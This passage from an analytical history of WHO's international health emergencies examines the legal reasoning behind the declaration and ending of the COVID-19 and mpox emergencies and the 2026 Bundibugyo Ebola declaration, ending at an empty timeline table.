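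The polio and Zika committees worked under the same Regulations, which until 2025 included no test for when to end an emergency. If the polio committee had followed the Zika committee's reasoning, it could have advised ending its emergency years ago, because scientists know what causes polio and the long-term programme that the Zika committee wanted WHO to build has existed for polio since 1988. The polio committee's reasoning would have kept the Zika emergency open for as long as the virus could cross borders, perhaps to this day, because Zika still circulates at low levels in many countries. The committees probably differed because of what governments had promised beforehand. Governments had committed to eradicating polio, so every exported case still counted as a setback, but nobody had promised to eradicate Zika, so WHO could accept that the virus would stay and end the emergency.

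## COVID-19, 2020–2023: a divided start and a planned end

When the COVID-19 committee first met in January 2020, several members wanted to wait because scientists knew so little about the disease, although the Zika committee had treated similar uncertainty as a reason to declare an emergency. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January, a week after that first meeting. He ended it on 5 May 2023, after more than a year of preparation. By then countries had reported almost seven million deaths, and Tedros put the true toll at 20 million or more.

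### From Wuhan to the first meeting

WHO learned on 31 December 2019 of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The city's health authority had sent hospitals a notice, which a Chinese business publication reported. Surveillance networks picked up the report, Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to WHO about it, and WHO's office in China saw a bulletin that the Wuhan authority had posted. The 2005 revision lets WHO act on unofficial reports, so it did not have to wait for Beijing to notify it. On 3 January it asked China for verification and received details of 44 cases the same day. It alerted all governments on 5 January.

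This chronology comes from *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up after the Assembly called for a review. The panel's chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who was president of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic.

Chinese scientists had identified a new coronavirus, related to the one that causes SARS, and its genetic sequence became public on 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China two days later. On 20 January Chinese experts announced on national television that the virus was passing between people and had infected health workers. Tedros convened an Emergency Committee for 22 January, just over three weeks after WHO first heard of the outbreak.

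### Two days of disagreement

The committee met by teleconference under Didier Houssin, who had been France's director-general of health during the H1N1 pandemic. Its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. At the end of the first day they advised that it was not, although they all considered the situation urgent. Tedros told reporters that he needed more information, according to Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020).

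That day China announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and Tedros asked the members to meet again on 23 January to consider them. Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases, 17 of them fatal. A quarter of the patients were severely ill. The virus had passed through four generations of cases in Wuhan and two elsewhere in China. A preliminary estimate was that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. The members remained divided and offered to meet again within about ten days. Tedros called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one (Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020)).

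WHO's published account of the meeting does not give the number of members on each side, but it records that several considered a declaration premature because of the PHEIC's "restrictive and binary nature". They asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, as Stocking's panel had done after the West African Ebola epidemic.

They objected mainly to the kind of alert available. The committee warned that infected travellers might appear in any country, and it called for an international mission to China and for governments to share their data. A new virus related to SARS was also hard to describe as ordinary. By the committee's own account, then, the outbreak probably met the definition on 23 January.

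The members who wanted to wait had reason to be uncertain. Nobody knew how easily the virus spread outside households and hospitals, the few cases abroad were mostly in people who had been to China, and the closure of Wuhan might have contained the outbreak. But the members did not need proof of spread abroad to recommend declaring an emergency, and Chan had declared the Zika emergency on weaker evidence.

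### The declaration of 30 January

Tedros travelled to China and reconvened the committee on his return. In the week since its last meeting, confirmed cases in China had risen from 557 to 7,711, probably in part because laboratories were catching up with untested samples. Another 83 people had fallen ill in 18 other countries. Seven of them had not been to China, and the virus had spread between people in three of those countries. These figures appear in WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). This time the committee unanimously advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day.

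The committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. It advised against restricting travel or trade. It asked governments to see the declaration as a sign of support and appreciation for China. Critics, including President Donald Trump, later cited such praise as evidence that WHO had deferred to Beijing. The praise was excessive, because whether a disease threatens other states does not depend on how well the affected government has behaved. But the praise does not show that China delayed the declaration, and the members who hesitated on 23 January had given other reasons.

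Governments largely did the opposite of what the committee advised. On 31 January the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China, and dozens of countries imposed their own restrictions. Far fewer began the testing and contact tracing the committee had recommended.

### What the Independent Panel found

The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the committee's first meeting on 22 January. Tedros could therefore have declared the emergency about a week earlier than he did. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* calls that week lost, but reports that the Panel blamed member states for most of the failures and did not single out any country, including China.

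Its legal reasoning was imprecise, because the criteria it set out were the Annex 2 questions that states use to decide whether to notify WHO of an event, not the definition of a PHEIC. Its conclusion is still right, because the evidence before the committee on 23 January also met that definition.

More broadly, the Panel criticized the Regulations for encouraging caution. They require WHO to verify reports and protect confidential information step by step, while a respiratory virus may spread within days. WHO had warned in early January that the virus might be passing between people, and the Panel thought WHO should have told governments to assume that it was until the evidence showed otherwise. Such a rule would have produced some false alarms, but those would have done little harm if WHO had asked only for precautions such as masks in hospitals.

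An earlier declaration probably would not have changed much. The Panel acknowledged that the world might have ended up in much the same position, because countries did relatively little once they had the warning (Medical Xpress (2021)). It called February 2020 "a lost month". Some governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond. To others, waiting seemed better than acting against a disease of unknown severity. Governments that did nothing for five weeks after the declaration on 30 January would probably have done nothing for six weeks if it had come on 23 January.

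According to Health Policy Watch, the Panel also wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without the approval of the government concerned, and to send investigators at short notice. It proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General, who would then not need governments' votes for re-election. Member states did not adopt the single term, and in 2022 they re-elected Tedros for another five years.

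### The word "pandemic"

WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, when 114 countries had reported about 118,000 cases. The word had no legal effect because the Regulations did not contain it, and Tedros had already issued the strongest alert they allowed. He used the word partly because he was alarmed at how little governments were doing.

The Independent Panel found that a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March 2020, after WHO used the word "pandemic". It examined 28 countries, chosen to represent different regions and the best, worst and median death rates. Those that recognised the threat early did much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to contain the virus aggressively, and several had learned from SARS.

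It is less clear that the word "pandemic" itself prompted the other governments to act. The Panel noted that governments which acted in March often already had widespread infections at home or hospitals filling with patients. Italy ordered a national lockdown on 9 March, two days before WHO used the word. Its neighbours could see what was happening in its hospitals and would probably have acted that month anyway. The comparison between countries is also only suggestive, because governments that acted early differed from the rest in other ways, such as their experience of earlier epidemics and their administrative capacity.

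Many people misunderstood the alerts. Few outside the field knew that the declaration of 30 January was WHO's highest alert at the time, and pressure grew during February for WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. In 2023 Helen Branswell, a specialist health reporter at the American news site STAT, said she and many others had taken the statement of 11 March as a formal declaration. The same confusion had arisen over H1N1, and the 2024 amendments created a higher legal alert, the pandemic emergency, to try to remove it.

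### Three years of renewals

The committee met 15 times, and Tedros extended the emergency after each meeting from the third to the fourteenth. He also kept issuing temporary recommendations for more than two years after May 2021, when they should have lapsed under the same two-Assembly limit as the polio recommendations.

By January 2022 the highly contagious Omicron variant was causing record numbers of infections. The committee unanimously agreed that month that the pandemic was still an extraordinary event that required a coordinated response, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IHR Emergency Committee* (2022). Houssin later said that members at the same meeting suggested WHO begin preparing for the end of the emergency by working out what criteria to use, what precautions to take and how to explain the change to the public.

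Starting then was sensible because immunity from vaccines and earlier infections was making severe illness less common even as cases rose. The averages below come from WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which reproduces a later Review Committee's report.

| Period | Reported cases per week | Reported deaths per week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January to 27 March 2022 | nearly 16 million | more than 57,000 |
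| 26 September 2022 to 22 January 2023 | 3 million | more than 16,000 |
| 23 January to 2 April 2023 | about 1 million | 8,000 |
| 3 April to 2 July 2023 | about 463,000 | below 3,000 by the end of the period |

The fall in reported cases exaggerates the decline in infections, since countries were testing fewer people and wastewater samples suggested that far more people were infected than were reported. The fall in reported deaths is more reliable. Some deaths also went unreported, but hospital and intensive care admissions were falling too in the countries that still reported them.

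Governments had meanwhile begun to treat the crisis as over. In September 2022, Tedros said that the end was in sight but the world was not there yet. A few days later, President Joe Biden said that the pandemic was over in the United States. The committee met in July and on 13 October, when Tedros extended the emergency again (PAHO (2022)).

### January 2023: a transition point

When the committee met for the fourteenth time, on 27 January 2023, China had recently abandoned its strict controls and was going through a huge wave of infections. Tedros told the members that countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks. Governments were also sending WHO less data on deaths, hospital admissions and genetic sequences, which made the danger harder to judge.

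The Emergency Committee's members thought that the pandemic might be approaching an inflexion point. Tedros accepted their advice, said the pandemic was probably at a transition point, and kept the emergency in force. The *Statement on the fourteenth meeting* (2023), published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists the members' doubts about ending it. COVID-19 still killed more people than other respiratory infections. Too few people in poorer countries, and too few of those most at risk everywhere, had been vaccinated. New variants were unpredictable, and many people had lasting symptoms for which there was little care.

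The committee discussed whether WHO still needed the emergency declaration to keep the world's attention and what might go wrong if it ended. It was more justified in weighing such consequences than the 2019 committee on Ebola in eastern Congo, because COVID-19 was still killing about 20,000 people a week and could reasonably count as an extraordinary event.

It then asked WHO to do three things before the next meeting:

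- propose another way to keep governments' attention on COVID-19, possibly through standing recommendations
- assess how an end to the emergency would affect the approval of vaccines, tests and treatments
- speed up the inclusion of COVID-19 in the global system that monitors influenza

### The fifteenth meeting

The committee met for the last time on 4 May 2023. WHO still rated the global risk from COVID-19 as high, but weekly deaths, hospital admissions and intensive care admissions had fallen sharply, and most people had some immunity. The variants in circulation did not appear to cause more severe illness than earlier ones. Health authorities had given 13.3 billion doses of vaccine, and 82% of people over 60 had completed a first course.

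Members considered the three conditions in the definition and concluded that COVID-19 was no longer "an unusual or unexpected event". That phrase comes from Annex 2, but the members evidently meant that the disease was no longer extraordinary. WHO's published report of the meeting does not record a finding that the risk of international spread had ended or that countries no longer needed to coordinate, but one unmet condition was enough for COVID-19 to fall outside the definition.

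Houssin told reporters the next day that two or three members had been "a bit hesitant" but joined the consensus, according to the WHO (2023) transcript. He compared the change of status to a hermit crab moving between shells, when it is briefly exposed. The members worried that a more dangerous variant might surprise them, that the public would stop taking precautions, that people would lose access to vaccines, and that WHO would have no expert advice for a time. They accepted these risks because, in Houssin's view, an emergency was the wrong tool for a disease that had become chronic.

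Tedros accepted the advice and declared the emergency over "with great hope". He said that COVID-19 was still a global health threat and had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week (roughly 3,400 people), counting only the deaths that WHO knew about. He said the worst thing any country could do was to use the news as a reason to let down its guard or dismantle what it had built. He promised to convene another committee if the virus again put the world in danger.

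Tedros did not make the termination depend on what governments did next, and he could not have done so under the Regulations. His promise to reconvene a committee was a statement of intent, since he could already do that for any event.

He also did not declare the pandemic over. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters that WHO would never do so, and that pandemics usually end only when the next one begins. Ryan's distinction between the emergency and the pandemic was legally correct, but Branswell warned him that many people would take the announcement as the end of the pandemic. WHO had encouraged the same confusion in 2020 by relying on "pandemic", a word with no legal definition, to make governments act.

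### How WHO prepared the end

WHO was better prepared to end this emergency than the earlier ones. By May 2023 it had prepared most of the long-term arrangements that would replace the emergency, whereas Chan had lacked such arrangements when she ended the Zika emergency.

The WHO's new Strategic Preparedness and Response Plan, published in the week of the decision, ran until April 2025. It was meant to help governments move from emergency measures to managing COVID-19 alongside other diseases. It covered surveillance, community protection, clinical care, access to vaccines and treatments, and emergency coordination.

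WHO also reviewed its Emergency Use Listing, the procedure by which it checks unlicensed vaccines, tests and medicines so that countries and UN agencies can use them in an emergency. Many poorer countries rely on that assessment because their own regulators cannot do a full one. The committee heard that Tedros would keep the procedure open after the PHEIC ended, so listed vaccines and tests would remain available while manufacturers applied for WHO's normal approval. Most COVID-19 treatments were already licensed for other illnesses.

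The last part of the plan was to replace temporary recommendations with standing ones, which no Director-General had issued before under the present Regulations. Tedros needed a Review Committee's advice first, so he used Article 15 to keep temporary recommendations in place until 4 August. These recommendations changed little from January to May. In both months he asked governments to vaccinate people at high risk, report data on the virus, ease travel restrictions and not require proof of vaccination from travellers.

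Preben Aavitsland, who had chaired the June 2019 meeting on Ebola, led the 20-member Review Committee, which met on 27 July and 2 August. Most members thought that standing recommendations were necessary, but some feared that these would draw attention away from more pressing diseases, or thought that ordinary technical advice would serve better. The latter objection was reasonable, because WHO can advise governments without formal recommendations. The members with doubts eventually agreed that standing recommendations might be useful.

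The standing recommendations took effect on 9 August 2023 and were to last until 30 April 2025, according to WHO's *Standing recommendations for COVID-19*. The temporary recommendations had expired five days earlier, leaving a short gap of the kind the Emergency Committee had wanted to avoid, though it seems to have done no harm. Tedros has since extended the standing recommendations twice, most recently until 30 April 2027 (WHO's *Extension of the Standing recommendations for COVID-19* (2026)).

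### What ended and what did not

Ending the emergency also ended the regular meetings at which outside experts reviewed it and the recommendations. It did not end governments' duty to report dangerous new events to WHO or repeal any national law. Most countries had already returned to something like normal life, as Tedros acknowledged in his announcement. The United States had decided in January to let its federal public health emergency expire on 11 May, so that date did not depend on WHO's decision. Avian Flu Diary (2023), a blog on infectious diseases, described WHO as following countries' nearly unanimous decision to scale down their response.

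The effect of ending the emergency on funding is harder to establish, because a PHEIC has no budget of its own. COVAX, the international scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, continued until the end of 2023. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it, then kept supporting lower-income countries. The Review Committee's report describes countries cutting money and staff for monitoring the virus, but the decline in reporting had begun well before May 2023. The end of the emergency may have made further cuts easier to justify, though nobody has measured this.

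### Whether it ended too late

The argument that WHO waited too long to end the emergency relies on WHO's own account of the evidence. Tedros said in May 2023 that the pandemic had been on a downward trend for more than a year. If COVID-19 had become an established disease that countries could manage during that time, WHO kept the emergency in place for longer than the International Health Regulations justified. Governments had stopped treating COVID-19 as an emergency, and if most of them ignore one alert, they may take the next one less seriously.

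This argument is plausible from autumn 2022 at the earliest. Countries were then reporting far fewer deaths than in the first months of the year, and most no longer restricted daily life. But an average of more than 16,000 people a week were still dying between late September and late January, and nobody knew what the virus would do as it spread through China's population of 1.4 billion. If the WHO had ended the emergency in October, it would have had to defend that decision within three months.

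The delay between January and May is harder to defend on legal grounds alone. Some of what the committee asked for in January concerned the handover, not whether the event was still extraordinary. But the wait allowed WHO to settle the position of vaccines and tests, and it placed little burden on anyone because the recommendations by then included lifting travel restrictions. WHO would have done better to complete these preparations in 2022, when the committee first asked for them. It could then have ended the emergency as soon as the Chinese wave subsided.

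### Whether it ended too early

The opposite criticism is that the virus was still killing thousands of people a week when WHO removed its highest alert. Protection was also very uneven. The Review Committee reported that by June 2023 about 8% of health workers in low-income countries had received a booster, against 31% of health workers worldwide. At the press conference, Paul Adepoju, a reporter for Nature, asked what the decision would mean for African countries that had not met their targets. Kate O'Brien, WHO's head of immunisation, said vaccination would continue but admitted that coverage of people at high risk was still far too low.

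The decision has held up well against the danger that most worried the committee, a more lethal variant. A new descendant of Omicron caused a large wave at the end of 2023, and countries reported almost 10,000 deaths that December, fewer per week than in the week before the termination. WHO's count of reported deaths rose by less than 200,000 in the two years after May 2023, compared with 6.9 million in the previous three and a half. The later figure is less complete because many countries stopped reporting, but a rise in deaths on the scale of 2021 would have been visible in hospitals and national death registers.

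The warning about attention has more support. Tedros had asked countries not to dismantle their systems, but by August WHO was reporting that many were cutting their monitoring of the virus. As a result, WHO had only moderate confidence in its risk assessment. Keeping the emergency in force would probably not have prevented this, since surveillance had already been shrinking before it ended.

Tomo Deguchi of the Japanese news agency Kyodo asked whether ending the emergency would slow the negotiations on a pandemic agreement. Ryan and Tedros said no, and Tedros expected a result by May 2024. The Assembly adopted the agreement a year after that. Disputes between rich and poor countries over sharing vaccines and samples of dangerous viruses probably caused most of the delay, and they began before the emergency ended.

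Six days after ending the COVID-19 emergency, Tedros also ended the one for mpox.

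## Mpox, 2022–2025: two emergencies and a declaration against the committee's majority

Mpox, known as monkeypox until WHO renamed it in November 2022, is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes fever, muscle aches and a painful rash. Tedros has declared two emergencies over it. He declared the first in July 2022, although nine members of his Emergency Committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, and ended it in May 2023. He declared the second in August 2024, after a new variant had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbours, and ended it in September 2025.

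### The advice of June 2022

Scientists discovered the mpox virus in 1958 in research monkeys in Denmark, and doctors found the first human case in 1970 in a small child in central Africa. For decades people caught it mostly from wild animals and sometimes passed it to their families. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, but countries stopped giving it once smallpox was gone, so the number of people without immunity kept growing. The virus has two main branches, called clades. Clade I, from central Africa, has usually been more lethal than clade II, from west Africa.

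In May 2022 clade II mpox began to spread in Europe and then in the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. Many of the first patients had no link to the African countries where the disease was known, which suggested that the virus had been spreading unnoticed. The committee met on 23 June, chaired by Jean-Marie Okwo-Bele, a Congolese doctor who had run WHO's vaccines department. By then 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases and one death.

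A few members disagreed, but the committee resolved by consensus that the outbreak was not a PHEIC at that stage, according to PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). Tedros accepted the advice and later said that 11 members had opposed a declaration and three had supported one.

The committee's findings supported declaring a PHEIC. Its members noted that many aspects of the outbreak were unusual, accepted that the response required international collaboration, and unanimously acknowledged "the emergency nature of the event". The virus had already spread to dozens of countries. These points cover the whole definition of a PHEIC, and the committee did not identify any unmet condition in its published reasons. Gregg Gonsalves, a Yale epidemiologist who advised the committee without being a member, called the decision misguided and said the outbreak had met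 all the criteria.

The members had reasons to wait. Cases seemed to be levelling off in some of the first countries affected, and the members feared that stigma would keep patients away from clinics. They also listed developments that should prompt a new assessment, including faster growth in cases, cases among sex workers, spread to more countries, a marked increase in the African countries that already had the disease, and more severe illness.

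### Nine against, six in favour

Fifteen of the 16 members met again on 21 July. Since January, 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases, and five people had died, three in Nigeria and two in the Central African Republic. WHO reported that only two of the nine considerations on the June list had changed significantly. More countries had found their first cases, and cases had increased in parts of west and central Africa. The illness was about as severe as before.

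The members who favoured a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three conditions in the definition. Reported cases were rising, and the true number was probably higher. Infections in children and pregnant women reminded them of the early years of HIV. They also feared that the virus would establish itself permanently in populations that had lost their immunity to smallpox. A declaration could bring in money and help poorer countries obtain vaccines. These members thought the risk of stigma should be addressed but did not justify withholding a declaration.

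Their opponents replied that WHO's own risk assessment, high in Europe and moderate everywhere else, had not changed since June. Twelve countries had most of the cases, none of them showed exponential growth, and some showed early signs of a decline. The illness seemed mild, and health workers could still stop the spread by concentrating on men with multiple male partners. These members also expected a declaration to do harm, since it might increase discrimination, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and create demand for scarce vaccine among people who did not need it. It would not necessarily help African countries build the laboratories they lacked.

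The arguments about harm repeat the mistake the committee made in 2019 over Ebola in eastern Congo. The arguments about the epidemic carry more legal weight. A mild disease that was levelling off in a few countries might not be extraordinary, but that claim does not appear in WHO's summary of the opponents' views. The opponents' forecast was partly right, since weekly cases peaked in Europe in July and worldwide in August, though nobody could have been sure of that on 21 July.

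### Tedros's reasons

Tedros declared the emergency on Saturday 23 July, when the count had passed 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. At a press conference, of which WHO (2022) published the transcript, he went through the five matters that Article 12(4) told him to consider:

- Governments had reported rapid spread to many countries that had not seen the virus before.
- The outbreak met the three conditions for a PHEIC.
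- The committee had reached no consensus.
- The scientific evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns.
- There was a clear risk of further international spread, though little risk yet of interference with traffic.

On the second point, Tedros cited the definition rather than the Annex 2 questions that the Regulations refer to. This made no practical difference because the event had to meet the definition anyway. He treated the lack of knowledge as a reason to act, as the Zika committee had in 2016.

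The committee's published report did not include the division of opinion, which became public because Helen Branswell of STAT asked for it. Tedros answered that nine members had been against and six in favour, and explained that members do not formally vote but go round the table to see where the majority lies. He said he had to act as "a tie-breaker" because the result was close and there was no consensus.

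The decision was lawful, since Tedros had the final say under Article 49, had heard the committee and had given reasons on every point. His description of himself as a tie-breaker was less accurate, because the committee was split nine to six against a declaration and his power to decide does not depend on a tie.

Mike Ryan told the same press conference that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had not reached a consensus. Deol (2022), in *WHO declares monkeypox public health emergency of international concern*, wrote that Tedros had overruled the committee. Ryan was right in the narrow sense that the committee had given no collective advice. But in June an 11-to-three split had counted as a consensus, and the Regulations do not say how large a minority must be before a consensus fails. A Director-General who decides this case by case could say that the committee had given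 no advice when its advice was unwelcome. Tedros would have been more candid if he had said that he disagreed with the majority.

### Leadership and the committee's standing

Kai Kupferschmidt, a reporter for Science, pointed out that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC under the 2005 Regulations without the committee's recommendation. Lawrence Gostin praised the decision as politically brave and thought it could only improve WHO's reputation. WHO's earlier record supports him. Tedros had accepted the committee's three refusals to recommend a declaration over eastern Congo, but in July 2022 he decided for himself that mpox met the definition. Inquiries into the West African Ebola epidemic had raised the concern that a Director-General would be too timid with governments, but in this case he was bolder than his experts.

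The decision could also weaken the committee. Specialists may be less willing to serve if the Director-General can set aside what most of them advise. Governments that dislike a declaration can cite the majority against it. A later Director-General under pressure from a powerful state could also use the precedent to justify ignoring a committee that wants an emergency declared.

The damage in this case seems to have been small. In October the committee agreed by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria (PAHO, *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee*, 2022). This shows that the nine kept working with Tedros after he rejected their view in July. It does not prove that they had been wrong then, since it is easier to continue an emergency than to start one. In February 2023 the committee advised him to keep the emergency in place while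 countries began planning to include mpox in their programmes for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections (PAHO, *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee*, 2023).

### The end of the first emergency

Eleven of the committee's 15 members met on 10 May 2023, and Tedros ended the emergency the next day. He told them that countries had reported almost 90% fewer cases in the previous three months than in the three before. According to WHO's *Fifth Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2023), the members cited the fact that the illness had not become more severe and that recent large gatherings had not led to new surges. WHO still rated the global risk as moderate, and much was still uncertain, but the members considered the remaining problems long-term ones that emergency measures did not suit. They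 advised issuing standing recommendations instead. The Zika committee had reasoned similarly.

The obvious objection to ending the emergency was that mpox was still spreading in Africa. Joi (2023) wrote in *Mpox is no longer officially a public health emergency*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, that people in Africa and Latin America had few vaccines or treatments. Tedros himself warned that new waves were possible, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO declares end to mpox global health emergency*.

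The committee's own report contains the best evidence for the objection. Thirteen African countries had confirmed only about 1,500 cases since January 2022, most of them in Nigeria and Congo, and WHO's regional office had little information about how people were catching the virus. A low count of confirmed cases is weak evidence of low spread where few laboratories can test. Many low-income countries had no access to vaccines, medicines or tests, and the committee noted that countries had brought the outbreak under control largely without outside funding. Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom briefed the members, but Congo, which had briefed them in June 2022, did not.

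The global fall of almost 90% mostly reflected Europe and the Americas, while mpox was getting worse in Congo. By 12 November 2023 the country had reported 12,569 suspected cases that year, more than in any earlier year, and 581 of them were fatal.

Tedros kept temporary recommendations in place for a transition period. Preben Aavitsland, who also led the Review Committee on COVID-19, chaired another on mpox, and Tedros issued standing recommendations on 21 August 2023. In his preface to the committee's report, published that month (WHO, 2023), Aavitsland looked ahead to how countries could act "as the elimination phase unfolds", which was a fair description of Europe but not of central Africa.

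### Two declarations in two days

In September 2023 doctors began to see an unusual number of mpox patients in Kamituga, a gold-mining town in eastern Congo. Many were sex workers. Laboratories found a new variant of the central African virus, clade Ib, which was passing from person to person through sexual and other close contact. In July 2024 it reached Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, none of which had reported mpox before. Meanwhile, an older form of clade I was killing mainly children in other parts of Congo. By mid-August Congo had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year.

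The African Union's health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), declared an emergency before WHO did. Its head, Jean Kaseya, declared a public health emergency of continental security on 13 August 2024. According to Chatham House's *The global response to the mpox outbreak in Africa will show if* (2024), the Union gave the agency this power in 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some people worried that it would overlap with WHO's mandate.

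The African procedure resembles WHO's in that the agency's head decides and an expert group advises him. allAfrica's *Mpox Outbreaks in Africa Constitute a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security* reports that 15 of the group's 20 members met the day before the declaration. They widened the definition of a continental emergency in Africa CDC's statute to cover any significant event that put other countries at risk and needed immediate action across the continent. They then drew up criteria in nine areas, including disease severity, vaccine supply, public concern and political considerations.

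The advisers rewrote the legal test the day before they applied it, which was awkward, and a government that objected to the declaration could have questioned their authority to do so. But the African group was more open than WHO is in practice, because it listed politics among its criteria. The legal basis was also stated inconsistently, as Article 3(e) of the statute in Kaseya's speech (Africa CDC, 2024) and as paragraph F in the announcement carried by NBC Namibia.

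The continental declaration had no effect under the IHR. It also did not prompt WHO to act. CIDRAP's *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox* reported that Tedros had already called an Emergency Committee meeting for the next day. The declaration did show that a regional body could raise an alarm without waiting for WHO. If WHO had refused to declare an emergency, African governments would still have had an official alert and a body to coordinate their response.

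The new committee met on 14 August 2024. Dimie Ogoina, a Nigerian infectious disease specialist, chaired it, and Okwo-Bele was a member. It advised that the mpox upsurge was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day (PAHO's *WHO Director-General declares mpox outbreak a public health emergency of international concern* (2024)). He issued temporary recommendations five days later. On 15 August, Sweden confirmed the first case of clade Ib outside Africa.

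In 2024, African countries recorded 80,276 suspected cases and 1,340 deaths, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Why Mpox was removed as public health emergency in Africa*.

### WHO and Africa CDC disagree about the end

The committee met for the fifth time on 4 September 2025 and advised that mpox was no longer an international emergency. Tedros ended the emergency the next day, two weeks before the amended rules on ending a PHEIC took effect. He cited sustained declines in cases and deaths in Congo and other affected countries, including Burundi, Sierra Leone and Uganda (eNCA's *WHO chief lifts global mpox emergency*). He added that scientists now better understood how the virus spread and who was most at risk, and that the worst-affected countries had built a lasting capacity to respond (CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*). He warned that flare-ups were still possible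 and that young children and people with HIV still needed protection.

Africa CDC's advisers had reviewed the same epidemic on 2 September and reached the opposite conclusion. Their advice, which Africa CDC (2025) announced on the day WHO's committee met, was to keep the continental emergency to preserve political will, raise money and keep countries alert. They warned that ending it too early could lead to complacency and less funding. The following week an Africa CDC official said that cases were rising in Kenya, Liberia, Ghana and Nigeria, although they were falling in the countries with the most patients (CIDRAP's *Hot spots shift in Africa’s mpox battle as cholera activity spikes*).

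Both decisions are defensible. Falling deaths and stronger national programmes made mpox less extraordinary, which supports WHO's decision. Most of the reasons Africa CDC's advisers gave concerned what an emergency does for the response, which their criteria allowed them to consider. They were also monitoring only Africa, and the rise in four countries there mattered more for the continent than for the world.

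Kaseya ended the continental emergency on 22 January 2026, on his advisers' recommendation (Africa CDC's *Lifting of Mpox As a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security (Phecs)* (2026)). Suspected cases had fallen by 40% and confirmed cases by 60% between early and late 2025, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Declares End to Mpox As Continental Health Emergency* (2026). For more than four months, governments in Africa had been given conflicting official answers on whether mpox was an emergency. This could confuse the public, but it also let WHO end its own alert while another remained in force.

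WHO also made sure this time that governments would still have formal advice when the emergency ended. Tedros had extended the 2023 standing recommendations in August 2024, a week after declaring the second emergency, so they ran alongside the temporary ones. On 20 August 2025, 16 days before the emergency ended, he extended them again until 20 August 2026 (WHO's *Extension of the standing recommendations for mpox* (2025)). Mpox has continued at a lower level. In May 2026, 32 countries reported 1,142 confirmed cases and three deaths, and two-thirds of the cases were in WHO's African region (WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox, external situation report 67* (2026)).

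### Whether the first ending was a mistake

The main argument that the first mpox emergency did not end too soon in May 2023, even though another was declared in August 2024, is that the two involved different clades of the virus. The first concerned the worldwide spread of clade II, which had largely subsided. The second concerned clade I, and as far as anyone knows, the Ib variant that spread across Congo's eastern borders did not reach people until about September 2023, so the committee could not have kept the first emergency open to address it.

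That answer is incomplete, because clade I was already spreading in Congo in the spring of 2023 and the committee knew how little information it had about the spread there. The shortages of tests and vaccines that it listed in May persisted when the new variant appeared. Congo received its first mpox vaccine for the epidemic on 5 September 2024.

A longer emergency would probably not have brought the vaccine to African countries sooner, since they had gone largely without it throughout the ten months of the first emergency. When Tedros declared that emergency, WHO knew of 16.4 million doses of the main vaccine, of which about a million were ready to use, and only about half of the countries reporting cases had secured any. The termination was probably justified under the Regulations, and the failure lay more in the weak support for African countries before and after it.

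WHO also reacted slowly to the change in Congo. In June 2022 the committee had listed developments that should prompt it to meet again. In May 2023 it gave no such list, but recommended vigilance about any significant new event that might require a new PHEIC. By the end of 2023 at least two developments on the June 2022 list had occurred in Congo, since the virus had reached sex workers and cases had increased sharply in a country where the disease was already established. WHO reported the first known sexual transmission of clade I in November 2023, but Tedros did not convene a new committee until August 2024.

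## Ebola in Congo and Uganda, 2026: a declaration before the committee met

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, two days after a laboratory had identified the virus and two days before his Emergency Committee met. He had taken nine months to convene a committee after the first signs that mpox was changing in Congo. It was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee, and the first declaration since the 2024 amendments took effect. Despite the early declaration, the epidemic became the second-largest outbreak of Ebola disease on record, after the West African one, with more than 11,300 reported cases and 5,500 deaths by mid-November.

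### From unexplained deaths to a declaration

The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the epidemics in West Africa and eastern Congo. The review article *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* lists only two earlier outbreaks, one in Uganda in 2007 with 131 suspected cases and one in Congo in 2012 with 77. Drug makers had little reason to invest in such a rare disease, and in May 2026 there was no approved vaccine or treatment for it.

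The first patients came from Mongbwalu, a mining area in Congo's Ituri province. WHO heard on 5 May that people there, including health workers, were dying of an unknown illness. Ten days later, according to *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, the national biomedical research institute in Kinshasa found the virus in eight of 13 samples. By then it had probably been spreading for about five weeks. GeneXpert, an automated system that many laboratories use to test for Ebola, cannot detect this species, which may be one reason the virus was not found sooner.

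| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
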